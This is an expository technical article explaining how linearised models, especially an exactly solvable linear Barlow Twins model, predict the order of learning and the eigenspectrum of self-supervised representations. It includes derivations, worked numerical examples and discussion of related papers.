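# What linearised models predict about the eigenspectrum of self-supervised representations

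## Self-supervised learning, eigenspectra and linearised models

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data, using a training signal that comes from the data. For example, the network learns to predict a hidden part of an image, or to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. The trained network turns an image into a vector of numbers, the image's representation, which people then use for other tasks. The results come close to those of supervised training. In *Barlow Twins*, Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network without labels, froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its representations. The classifier reached 73.2% accuracy on the 1000 classes of ImageNet, against 76.5% for the same kind of network trained with labels.

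It is harder to explain why self-supervised training produces the representations it does, because nobody can solve the training equations of a deep network. One line of theory replaces the network with a linear model, for which the equations sometimes have an exact solution. The solution gives the order in which directions of the representation grow and the variance along each direction at the end of training, and these final variances make up the eigenspectrum.

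### Views, projectors and losses

Most of the methods start from a positive pair, meaning two views of the same input. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, make each view by randomly cropping the image, distorting its colours and blurring it. Each view then passes through an encoder, or backbone, whose outputs are the backbone representation. The encoder is often a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with 2048 outputs. A smaller network, the projector, maps the representation to a second vector, the embedding, and the loss depends only on the embeddings. The embedding has 128 numbers in Chen and colleagues' default setting and 8192 in Barlow Twins. After training, engineers discard the projector and keep the encoder. Some methods also have a predictor, an extra module that takes the output for one view and predicts the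 output for the other.

A network can make the two views in every positive pair agree perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image. This useless solution is called complete collapse, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid it.

SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, is contrastive. A batch of N images gives 2N views, and for each positive pair the other 2(N−1) views serve as negatives. The loss is low when the two members of the pair are much more similar to each other than to the negatives. Barlow Twins needs no negatives. Its loss pushes the matrix of correlations between the two views' embeddings towards the identity matrix, so that each output number agrees across views and different output numbers do not repeat each other. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) uses a loss with three terms: the squared distance between paired embeddings, a penalty on any output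 number whose standard deviation over the batch falls below one, and a penalty on covariance between different output numbers.

BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, uses neither negatives nor a decorrelation penalty. An online network, which ends in a predictor, predicts the embedding that a target network gives for the other view. The target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's, and the gradient calculation treats its output as a constant, which is called stop-gradient. SimSiam, which Chen and He (2020) introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, drops the moving average but keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient. It maximises the cosine similarity between the prediction and the other view's embedding. When Chen and He removed only the stop-gradient, the loss fell at once to its minimum,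 the outputs collapsed to a constant, and ImageNet accuracy went from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance. A theory of these two methods cannot simply look for the minimum of a loss, because the minimum is the collapsed state. Grill and colleagues suspect that no loss exists for which BYOL's joint updates of the two networks are gradient descent.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the representation of a missing part of the input. In the image version, I-JEPA (*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, 2023), an encoder processes one block of an image, and a predictor estimates what a moving-average copy of the encoder outputs for several other blocks. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual outputs. Masked autoencoders predict the missing pixels instead. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*,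 He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide about 75% of an image's patches, encode the visible ones, and train a small decoder to minimise squared error on the hidden patches. They discard the decoder after training.

*From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) sorts self-supervised methods by their training target. The target can be another view's embedding (alignment), the input (reconstruction), or the representation of something the encoder has not seen (latent prediction). This sorting is useful for theory because alignment and latent prediction have a trivial constant solution, while reconstruction does not.

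### Reading a spectrum

Suppose a network gives N images the embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_N$, each with $d$ numbers, and let $\bar z$ be their average. The covariance matrix is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top .$$

The covariance matrix of $d$-dimensional embeddings is $d \times d$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in embedding space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the embeddings along its direction. The eigenspectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order. A mode is one of these directions together with its eigenvalue, followed through training.

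With $d=3$ and eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.25, the images form an elongated cloud with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 0.5 along its three principal axes. Three eigenvalues of 1.75 would give the same total variance, 5.25, but the cloud would be equally wide in every direction. With eigenvalues 5.25, 0 and 0, all the images lie on one line, and with three zeros they all lie at one point.

The rank of the matrix, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, is a crude summary, because rounding error can turn a zero into a nonzero and because a direction with variance 0.0001 counts as much as one with variance 4. Effective rank is a smoother count. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, who use it to compare trained models without labels, take a formula that Roy and Vetterli published in 2007. Divide the singular values of the N × d matrix of embeddings by their sum, so that they become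 proportions $p_k$, and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

For embeddings with mean zero, each singular value is proportional to the square root of a covariance eigenvalue. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25 give singular values in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.5, or proportions of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. The entropy of these proportions is 0.956, so the effective rank is about 2.6, compared with exactly 3 for three equal eigenvalues. Using 4, 1 and 0.25 in the formula instead of the singular values gives 1.95, so two published effective ranks are comparable only if they were computed with the same convention.

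Barlow Twins works with the cross-correlation matrix, which sets the embedding $z$ of one view against the embedding $z'$ of the other. Zbontar and colleagues normalise each entry so that it lies between −1 and 1. Theorists tend to drop the normalisation and make the matrix symmetric, as Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) do in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*:

$$C=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\left(z_i z_i'^\top+z_i' z_i^\top\right).$$

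The covariance matrix includes all variation in the embeddings, while the cross-correlation matrix includes only the variation that the views share. Suppose that along some direction the embedding is the sum of a part fixed by the image, with variance 1, and noise from random cropping, with variance 0.25 and independent between the views. The covariance eigenvalue is then 1.25, while the cross-correlation eigenvalue is 1 because the noise averages out of the product. Cross-correlation eigenvalues can also be negative, unlike variances. In their experiments, however, Simon and colleagues found quite similar eigenvalues for the two matrices.

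The eigenspectrum can reveal a milder kind of collapse. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with only the squared distance between views as the loss. The 128-dimensional embeddings shrank to a point, and a linear classifier on the representation reached 35.44% accuracy. Forcing each embedding dimension to have unit variance raised accuracy to 70.85%, but the average correlation between dimensions was 0.99, so the embeddings lay almost on a line. Hua and colleagues named this dimensional collapse. Removing the correlations as well raised accuracy to 84.41%.

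Dimensional collapse can occur even when training uses negative samples. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and found that some of the embedding's 128 covariance eigenvalues had dropped to zero. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the collapse appears after the projector but not in the backbone representation. Jing and colleagues found that without a projector, the collapse occurs in the backbone representation.

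### Gradient flow and a supervised precedent

Gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ in steps, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla L$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. If $\eta$ shrinks towards zero and we measure time as $\eta$ times the number of steps, the steps merge into a smooth path that obeys the differential equation $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L$. This limit, called gradient flow, leaves out the effects of large steps, momentum and the noise of small batches.

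Much of the later work is modelled on a supervised result. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, training them with squared error on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The simplest such network is $y=W_2W_1x$. The second matrix adds no expressive power, since the product is just another matrix, but it changes how the network learns because the gradient for each matrix contains the other one.

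Their solution assumes whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance), so that everything relevant in the data sits in the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength $s$. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the modes never interact. Each one reduces to two numbers, its weight $a$ in the first layer and its weight $b$ in the second:

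$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Starting from $a=b$, the product $u=ab$ follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

While $u$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at rate $2s/\tau$, but the increase is barely visible at first. It then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Starting from $u_0$, it reaches $s/2$ after a time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$. For $u_0=10^{-6}$ and strengths $s$ of 4, 1 and 0.25, these halfway times are about 1.9, 6.9 and 24.9 in units of $\tau$. Stronger modes therefore rise first, with a halfway time roughly inversely proportional to their strength.

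The order in which modes are learned depends on the network's depth. With a single weight matrix and the same whitened inputs, each mode follows $\tau\,dw/dt=s-w$. Starting from zero, every mode therefore covers the same fraction of the distance to its final value $s$ in the same time, regardless of its strength.

Saxe and colleagues also showed that when learning ends, a hidden layer with $N_2$ units keeps the $N_2$ strongest modes, each at strength $s$, and that every other fixed point is unstable. In simulations with 32 input patterns, linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well. A network with tanh nonlinearities did too, though they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), later work in this line qualitatively reproduced several features of how infants acquire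 concepts.

### What "linearised" can mean

The word covers three simplifications, and a result obtained under one of them need not hold under another.

Some models are linear in their inputs, such as a single-matrix model $Wx$ or a deep linear network. Jing and colleagues and Saxe and colleagues both developed theories of models of this kind.

A model can instead be linear in its parameters while remaining as nonlinear as one likes in its inputs. Near its starting weights $\theta_0$, any smooth network is approximately

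$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that for very wide networks this approximation can hold throughout training. The data then affect training only through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$, which measures how much a weight change made for one input also changes the output for another. Simon (2023), in a shorter article also titled *On the stepwise nature of self-supervised learning*, argues that a linear model merits careful study because its solution carries over to very wide networks once the kernel replaces the plain inner product of inputs. This argument does not directly apply to networks of practical width, because their kernels change during training. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a paper on networks with ReLU nonlinearities, makes the same distinction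 between deep linear networks and kernel theories.

| Model | Output linear in the input | Output linear in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix, $Wx$ | yes | yes |
| Deep linear network, $W_2W_1x$ | yes | no |
| Very wide nonlinear network in the kernel limit | no | yes |
| Ordinary deep network | no | no |

Finally, one can linearise the training equation around the collapsed state, where all weights are close to zero. The smallest example is a Barlow Twins model with one input number and one output number, $f(x)=wx$. Let $\gamma$ be the average product of the two views' inputs, and assume it is positive. In Simon and colleagues' simplified version of the loss,

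$$L=(1-\gamma w^2)^2,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=4\gamma w\,(1-\gamma w^2).$$

Near $w=0$ the second equation is roughly $dw/dt=4\gamma w$, so $w$ grows exponentially at rate $4\gamma$. This linear approximation predicts the early growth rate correctly, but it omits the term that stops the growth at $w^2=1/\gamma$.

The example also shows that training a linear model can be a nonlinear problem. The loss in ordinary regression is quadratic in the weights, but here it is quartic because both views pass through the same $w$. A single layer is therefore enough to produce a slow start followed by sudden growth. When there are many directions with different values of $\gamma$, it can also produce stepwise learning, in which modes grow one after another and the loss plateaus in between. Simon and colleagues stress the contrast with Saxe's networks, where stepwise learning comes from depth. They also cite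 a 2022 result by Ziyin and colleagues that most common self-supervised losses, expanded around zero weights, consist of a quadratic and a quartic term of the same general form. An analysis of one loss near collapse can therefore apply to several others.

### Sequence, identity and final spectrum

A solved linear model yields three separate predictions.

The *sequence* claim is that modes grow one at a time. To test it, we need only the eigenvalues at many points in training, and we don't need to know what the directions represent.

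*Identity* is the claim that the theory predicts which directions the network learns, usually the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that can be computed from the data, or from the data and the kernel. A network could satisfy the sequence claim but not this one if it learned other directions in an equally clear order. This risk is greater than in supervised learning because, as Simon and colleagues point out, their loss has many inequivalent global minima, whereas the loss of a deep linear network trained on labelled data typically does not. A minimal loss therefore does not show which directions the network learned.

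The *final spectrum* is the set of eigenvalues when training ends. How strongly a correct prediction of it supports the theory depends on the loss. In Saxe's network, the data determine the final strengths. Barlow Twins instead has the identity matrix as its target, whose eigenvalues are all one, so any successful run would produce a flat cross-correlation spectrum, whichever directions it learned and in whatever order. Nearly all of this theory also describes only the embeddings, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, while most users care about the spectrum of the backbone representation.

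## A linear Barlow Twins model solved exactly

The one-number model $f(x)=wx$ starts slowly and then rises suddenly, but it can't show an order of learning, which requires several directions that grow at different speeds. Simon and colleagues study a model that has them, which they call a "linear toy model" of Barlow Twins. A single matrix $W$ maps an input $x$ of $m$ numbers to an embedding $Wx$ of $d$ numbers. The model has no projector, so the embedding is its only representation.

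### The matrix of cross-view correlations

Take $n$ positive pairs $(x_i,x_i')$. Because each embedding is $Wx_i$, the weights come out of the sum that defines the cross-correlation matrix:

$$C=W\Gamma W^\top,\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\left(x_i x_i'^\top+x_i'x_i^\top\right).$$

$\Gamma$ has $m$ rows and $m$ columns and depends only on the data and the augmentations. It is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$ with real eigenvalues $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots$, and each eigenvalue is

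$$\gamma_j=\frac1n\sum_i (v_j\cdot x_i)(v_j\cdot x_i').$$

An eigenvalue is large when the inputs vary a lot along $v_j$ and the two views of an image have similar positions along it. Overall brightness is probably such a direction, since it differs between photographs and cropping mostly preserves it. The value of a pixel relative to its neighbour changes with almost every crop, so its contribution averages out to nearly zero.

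The loss is the sum of the squared entries of $C-I$:

$$L=\lVert W\Gamma W^\top-I\rVert^2 .$$

Besides dropping the normalisation, this loss weights all entries equally, whereas the published Barlow Twins loss weights the off-diagonal entries much less than the diagonal ones. With both changes, rotating the embedding space leaves the loss unchanged, and this symmetry makes the model solvable. The loss then depends only on the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of $C$: $L=\sum_k(1-\lambda_k)^2$.

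Differentiating the loss gives the gradient flow

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=4\,(I-W\Gamma W^\top)\,W\Gamma .$$

The factor $W\Gamma$ on the right makes weights grow fastest along input directions with large $\gamma$. The bracket on the left starts close to the identity and falls to zero along any embedding direction whose eigenvalue has reached 1, which stops growth in that direction.

### One equation for each direction

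The equation couples all the entries of $W$, but they separate for a special choice of starting weights. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the top $d$ eigenvectors of $\Gamma$, and suppose

$$W(0)=U\,S(0)\,V^\top,$$

where $U$ is any $d\times d$ rotation and $S(0)$ is diagonal with positive entries $s_j(0)$. Simon and colleagues call this an aligned initialisation. Each output direction (a column of $U$) starts out listening to exactly one eigenvector of $\Gamma$.

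Substitute this form into the flow. If $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the top $d$ eigenvalues, then $W\Gamma W^\top=U S^2\Lambda U^\top$, and the right-hand side becomes $4\,U(I-S^2\Lambda)S\Lambda V^\top$. It has the same $U$ and the same $V$ as $W$ itself, so neither changes during training. Only the diagonal entries move, each according to its own equation:

$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=4\gamma_j s_j\,(1-\gamma_j s_j^2).$$

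This is the one-number model again, with $\gamma_j$ in place of $\gamma$. It is simpler in terms of the embedding eigenvalue $\lambda_j=\gamma_j s_j^2$, which follows

$$\frac{d\lambda_j}{dt}=8\gamma_j\lambda_j(1-\lambda_j).$$

This is the logistic equation, familiar as a model of a population that grows exponentially until it nears a fixed limit. Its solution, and the matching solution for the singular value, are

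$$\lambda_j(t)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_j(0)}-1\right)e^{-8\gamma_j t}},\qquad
s_j(t)=\frac{e^{4\gamma_j t}}{\sqrt{s_j(0)^{-2}+\gamma_j\,(e^{8\gamma_j t}-1)}}.$$

For a small start, $\lambda_j$ reaches one half almost exactly at the critical time

$$\tau_j=-\frac{\log\!\left(s_j(0)^2\gamma_j\right)}{8\gamma_j}.$$

The wait depends on the initial weight size only through a logarithm, while $\gamma_j$ also divides the whole expression. Halving $\gamma_j$ therefore roughly doubles the wait. Starting with weights a thousand times smaller adds an amount proportional to $1/\gamma_j$.

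### Three modes, worked through

Let $\Gamma$ have eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1, let the embedding have three numbers, and start every singular value at 0.001.

| $\gamma$ | Starting $\lambda$ | Critical time | $\lambda$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9 between | Final $\lambda$ | Final singular value of $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1.7 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000005 | 3.6 | 3.1 and 4.2 | 1 | 1.41 |
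| 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 20.1 | 17.4 and 22.9 | 1 | 3.16 |

The loss starts at 3, one unit for each missing mode. It falls to 2 near $t=1.7$ and to 1 near $t=3.6$, then stays almost flat for more than ten units of time, so someone watching it might well conclude that training had finished. At $t=10$ the third eigenvalue is still only 0.0003. The loss drops to zero near $t=20$.

All three embedding eigenvalues end at 1. The values of $\gamma$ determine the order and timing of learning but don't affect the final spectrum of $C$. They do affect the final weights, whose singular values are $1/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$. The model therefore amplifies the direction with the smallest $\gamma_j$ most, by just enough to bring its eigenvalue in $C$ to 1.

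The spectrum is flat only for the cross-correlation matrix, after training has finished, and when the loss has no added penalty. Otherwise, it depends on $\gamma$.

Suppose the inputs have mean zero and each view adds independent variation of variance 0.05 along each of the three directions. The covariance eigenvalue of a mode is then $(\gamma_j+0.05)/\gamma_j$, or 1.05, 1.10 and 1.50 for the three modes. The weakest shared direction has the largest variance because the weights amplify both the shared and the unshared variation.

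If training stops at time $T$, modes with critical times well before $T$ have eigenvalues near 1, while those with critical times well after $T$ still have eigenvalues near 0. The number of large eigenvalues then equals the number of $\gamma$ values above about $\log(1/\lambda(0))/(8T)$.

Weight decay also changes the end point. Adding a penalty $\mu\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the loss adds $-2\mu s_j$ to the equation for $s_j$. A mode then grows from a small start only if $\gamma_j>\mu/2$, and settles at $\lambda_j=1-\mu/(2\gamma_j)$. With $\mu=0.1$, the three final eigenvalues are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, in the same order as $\gamma$. Practical training usually includes some weight decay, so an exactly flat spectrum is an idealisation even in the linear model.

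### Directions with negative eigenvalues

$\Gamma$ can have negative eigenvalues, because the product $(v\cdot x)(v\cdot x')$ is negative whenever $v\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x'$ have opposite signs. For example, a single pair of unit vectors with cosine similarity 0.9 gives a $\Gamma$ with eigenvalues 0.95, along $x+x'$, and −0.05, along $x-x'$, the direction in which the views differ.

If the same random procedure generates both views independently, then averaging over all possible views of every image turns $\Gamma$ into the average of $\mu_i\mu_i^\top$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean view of image $i$. This average has no negative eigenvalues. Without this averaging, in a finite training set with one pair per image, $\Gamma$ has exactly $n$ positive and $n$ negative eigenvalues when the $2n$ input vectors are linearly independent, and the rest are zero.

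For a negative $\gamma_j$ the growth equation reads

$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=-4|\gamma_j|\,s_j\,(1+|\gamma_j|s_j^2),$$

so the singular value shrinks to zero. The model does not learn such a direction at all, and this is the best it can do, because the direction's contribution to the loss, $(1+|\gamma_j|s_j^2)^2$, is smallest at $s_j=0$. If $\Gamma$ has fewer than $d$ positive eigenvalues, the loss cannot reach zero. With $p$ of them it stops at $d-p$, and $d-p$ of the embedding's directions stay collapsed. Directions with $\gamma_j=0$ get no gradient, so their weights keep whatever values they started with.

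### Why a small random start aligns itself

In practice, networks are not initialised with the eigenvectors of $\Gamma$, but the solution is still useful because small random weights end up following almost the same path. The early growth of the weights explains why.

While $W$ is tiny, $W\Gamma W^\top$ is negligible and the flow is approximately $dW/dt=4W\Gamma$. Let $w_j=Wv_j$ be the model's $d$-dimensional response to input direction $v_j$. Each $w_j$ grows as $w_j(t)=e^{4\gamma_j t}w_j(0)$, without changing direction. Random initial weights of size $\alpha$ give all the $w_j$ similar lengths, so $w_1$, which has the largest $\gamma_j$, soon dominates. It reaches a length of order 1 at about $t=\log(1/\alpha)/(4\gamma_1)$. By then the length of $w_2$ is only about $\alpha^{1-\gamma_2/\gamma_1}$, which is 0.03 for $\alpha=0.001$ and $\gamma_2=\gamma_1/2$.

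The first column saturates at an eigenvalue of 1, in an embedding direction $u_1$ that the random initialization determines. From then on, the factor $I-C$ removes the component along $u_1$ from the gradient. The part of $w_2$ along $u_1$ stops growing, while the perpendicular part continues to grow at rate $4\gamma_2$ and becomes the second mode. The third column loses its components along both earlier directions, and so on. Training thus performs the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which turns a list of vectors into perpendicular ones. The effective starting value $s_j(0)$ in the formula for the critical time is the length of what remains of $w_j(0)$ after these removals.

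Each mode uses up one dimension of the embedding. After $d$ modes, no perpendicular part is left, $C$ equals the identity, and growth stops. The columns for $\gamma_{d+1}$ and below are still tiny at that point and stay that way, so the model learns the top $d$ eigenvectors from a random start.

Simon and colleagues give this step as an informal derivation, not a theorem. A proof would have to bound the small errors that each stage carries into the next, and the derivation shows that these are largest when two eigenvalues are close. If $\gamma_2=0.9\gamma_1$, for example, then even with $\alpha=10^{-7}$ the second column has a length of about 0.2 when the first saturates, so the two no longer grow in separate stages. If the eigenvalues are equal, the model learns their directions together.

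In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) prove a related result for a supervised network with two weight matrices, squared error and whitened inputs. They start one matrix at zero and the other at a small multiple of a random matrix with perpendicular columns. As the starting scale $\rho$ goes to zero, the network's singular directions first turn towards those of the data, over a period whose length does not depend on $\rho$, while its singular values and loss stay at their starting values. The singular values and loss change only much later, at times proportional to $\log(1/\rho)$. At time $t=s\log(1/\rho)$, the network has recovered the data's singular values above $1/(2s)$, largest first, as far as its rank permits.

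The Barlow Twins formula has the same form. At $t=s\log(1/\alpha^2)$, the modes past their critical time are those with $\gamma$ above roughly $1/(8s)$. This resemblance makes the informal step more credible, but Martin and colleagues analyse a different loss and a structured initialisation, so their proof does not cover that step. They also show that when the number of directions to learn grows in proportion to the input dimension, the separate jumps merge into a continuous sweep down the spectrum, so learning is still ordered but has no plateaus.

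Fleissner, Anil and Ghoshdastidar (2024) analyse the same flow in an appendix to *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks*. They prove that if all eigenvalues of $C$ start strictly between 0 and 1, none ever exceeds 1 and the loss falls to zero at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t}$. Here $\eta=16\,\lambda_{\min}\,\gamma_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest starting eigenvalue of $C$ and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest absolute value of any nonzero eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. The result doesn't assume alignment, so no run that starts this way can get permanently stuck on a plateau.

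However, the bound can greatly overestimate the convergence time. In the three-mode example, $\eta$ is $1.6\times10^{-7}$, so the bound guarantees a loss below 0.01 only after about 36 million units of time, while the exact solution gets there at about $t=23$. The bound is this loose because it uses the slowest mode's initial growth rate for the entire run, although that mode speeds up. A random start can also violate the condition, since negative eigenvalues in $\Gamma$ can produce negative eigenvalues in $C$.

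### A simulation with image crops

Simon and colleagues tested the solution, including the informal step, before turning to deep ResNets. They took two random 20 by 20 pixel crops from each of 500 CIFAR-10 images to form positive pairs. Each crop has three colour channels, so each input has 1200 numbers. They trained a linear model with 50 outputs on the loss above, starting from independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation $10^{-7}$, and tracked the loss and the eigenvalues of $C$.

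The loss began at about 50 and fell in steps of 1. At each step one eigenvalue rose from near 0 to 1, and the steps came at the times the theory predicts.

The match is good evidence for the self-alignment argument, because the simulation started from random weights and used real images, whose $\Gamma$ nobody designed. The tiny starting weights make the steps easier to see. With $s(0)=10^{-7}$ and $\gamma$ near 1, an eigenvalue takes about 14% of its critical time to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, so two neighbouring steps stay separate only if the smaller $\gamma$ is below roughly 0.87 times the larger. With $s(0)=10^{-3}$, the ratio would have to be below about 0.73, and more of the steps would overlap. The simulation therefore confirms the theory in the regime most favourable to visible steps, and for a model that satisfies the theory's main assumption by construction.

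### Which of the zero-loss solutions

The loss is zero exactly when $W\Gamma W^\top=I$, and many matrices satisfy this. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) proves the condition for a kernel version of the loss and notes a family of solutions obtained by rescaling the eigenvectors by $1/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$ and then applying any rotation.

Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, point out that many pre-training losses determine a representation only up to a symmetry such as this rotation. They prove that the choice of rotation does not affect the minimum-norm least-squares predictor fitted to the representation.

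Choosing different eigenvectors does change the representation. Take the eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1 again, but with an embedding of only two numbers. The model can reach zero loss with any two of the three eigenvectors, and the final spectrum of $C$ is always flat. But the representations contain different information, and no rotation turns one into another. The solutions also differ in their sum of squared weights, $1/\gamma_i+1/\gamma_j$, which is 3 for the top two eigenvectors, 11 for the first and third, and 12 for the last two.

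Training from a small start reaches the solution with the smallest weights, and Simon and colleagues prove that the end point of the aligned path has the smallest weights of any zero-loss solution. To see why, write any solution as $W=USV^\top$, where $V$ now stands for any $d$ perpendicular input directions. The condition $W\Gamma W^\top=I$ becomes $V^\top\Gamma V=S^{-2}$. Restricting a symmetric matrix to a $d$-dimensional subspace cannot raise its $k$-th largest eigenvalue, so $1/s_k^2\le\gamma_k$ when the singular values are ordered from smallest to largest. Each $s_k$ is therefore at least $1/\sqrt{\gamma_k}$, and the top $d$ eigenvectors of $\Gamma$ attain all these bounds at once.

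This result depends on running gradient descent from small weights and does not follow from the loss alone. Starting from large weights, or using an optimiser that jumps straight to a minimum, could lead to any of the other solutions. Even gradient descent from small weights reaches the smallest solution exactly only in the limit as the initial weights go to zero, because weights along directions with $\gamma=0$ never move.

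Much of the theory of self-supervised learning studies minimisers and leaves out the path to them. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, define a graph whose nodes are all possible augmented images, with edges between images that can arise from the same original. They propose the loss

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right],$$

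where $x^+$ is another view of the same image and $x^-$ is an independent one. Its minimiser recovers the top eigenvectors of the graph's normalised adjacency matrix, up to a linear transformation. From this they prove that a linear classifier on the representation has low error, provided that few edges connect different classes and that the embedding has more dimensions than the graph has clusters.

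In that analysis, minimising the loss amounts to finding the best low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix, which keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. With the simplified Barlow Twins loss, every learned direction lowers the loss by exactly one, so the training dynamics alone determine which directions the linear model learns.

Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, derive the optimal embeddings for VICReg, SimCLR and Barlow Twins in closed form. They start from a matrix $G$ that has a 1 wherever two samples are views of the same thing. For all three losses, the optimal embeddings share their leading left singular vectors with $G$. No loss constrains the right singular vectors, so the embedding space can be rotated freely. When the model is linear, Barlow Twins recovers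 canonical correlation analysis, a classical method for finding the directions in which two sets of measurements are most correlated.

With only two views per image, $G$ splits into separate blocks, one per image, each with eigenvalues 1 and −1. All the leading eigenvectors therefore have eigenvalue 1, so for a sufficiently flexible network $G$ does not determine which of them a small embedding keeps. That must depend on something else, such as the architecture, the initial weights or the path of training.

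Work on downstream accuracy can avoid this issue. As Tinati and Tu describe it, a 2023 analysis by Cabannes and colleagues bounds the error on a later task in terms of the pre-training loss, for a VICReg-style loss. Such a bound can justify training to a low loss, but it doesn't predict the order of learning or the critical times. The linear model predicts both, but it requires assumptions that the other analyses do not. HaoChen and colleagues, for example, allow any function as the encoder in their central result.

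### Other losses near zero

The early part of the derivation uses very little about Barlow Twins. Expanding the loss in powers of $W$ gives

$$L=d-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[W\Gamma W^\top\right]+\mathrm{Tr}\left[W\Gamma W^\top W\Gamma W^\top\right].$$

The quadratic term drives the growth away from zero and the quartic term stops it. Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, derive the same form near $W=0$ for several common losses applied to a linear model:

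$$L\approx-\mathrm{Tr}\left[WBW^\top\right]+\text{a quartic term},$$

up to a constant. Odd powers drop out because rotating the embeddings does not change the loss. The losses differ mainly in the matrix $B$. Its eigenvectors are the directions that grow first, an eigenvalue $b$ gives a growth rate of $2b$, and a direction with negative $b$ shrinks back to zero.

To compute $B$, Ziyin and colleagues model a view as an image plus independent noise, and write the input covariance as the sum of a data part $A$ and an augmentation part $E$. In InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss, one term pulls two views of the same image together and suppresses growth along $E$. The other term pushes different images apart and promotes growth along both $A$ and $E$. To leading order, their effects along $E$ cancel, which leaves $B=A$. For the variant that SimCLR uses, the cancellation is incomplete and $B=A-E/N$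 for a dataset of $N$ images. A direction then collapses only if its variance from augmentation is at least $N$ times its variance from the data, which is unlikely for large $N$. Weight decay subtracts a constant from every eigenvalue of $B$ and makes collapse easier, as in the three-mode example.

Their entry for Barlow Twins does not match the expansion above. They give the quadratic term as $-2\,\mathrm{Tr}[W(A+E)W^\top]$, using the covariance of a single view, but the cross-correlation loss gives $\Gamma$ in place of $A+E$. Under their model of independent noise, the noise averages out of products between two views, so $\Gamma$ is simply $A$. With $A+E$, a direction that consists only of augmentation noise would grow, while with $\Gamma$ it gets no gradient on average. The calculation with $\Gamma$ is the one to use because it follows directly from the definition of the loss.

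Ziyin and colleagues also checked whether real networks behave like the linear model. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the SimCLR loss, multiplied the weights of its last layer by a range of factors, and computed the loss for each. With weak augmentation, zero weights were unstable, and the minima lay away from zero. Stronger augmentation changed the shape of the loss around zero in the way the linear theory associates with collapse, and a vision transformer behaved similarly. The agreement is qualitative, and the test covered only the last layer of a network whose other layers had already finished training.

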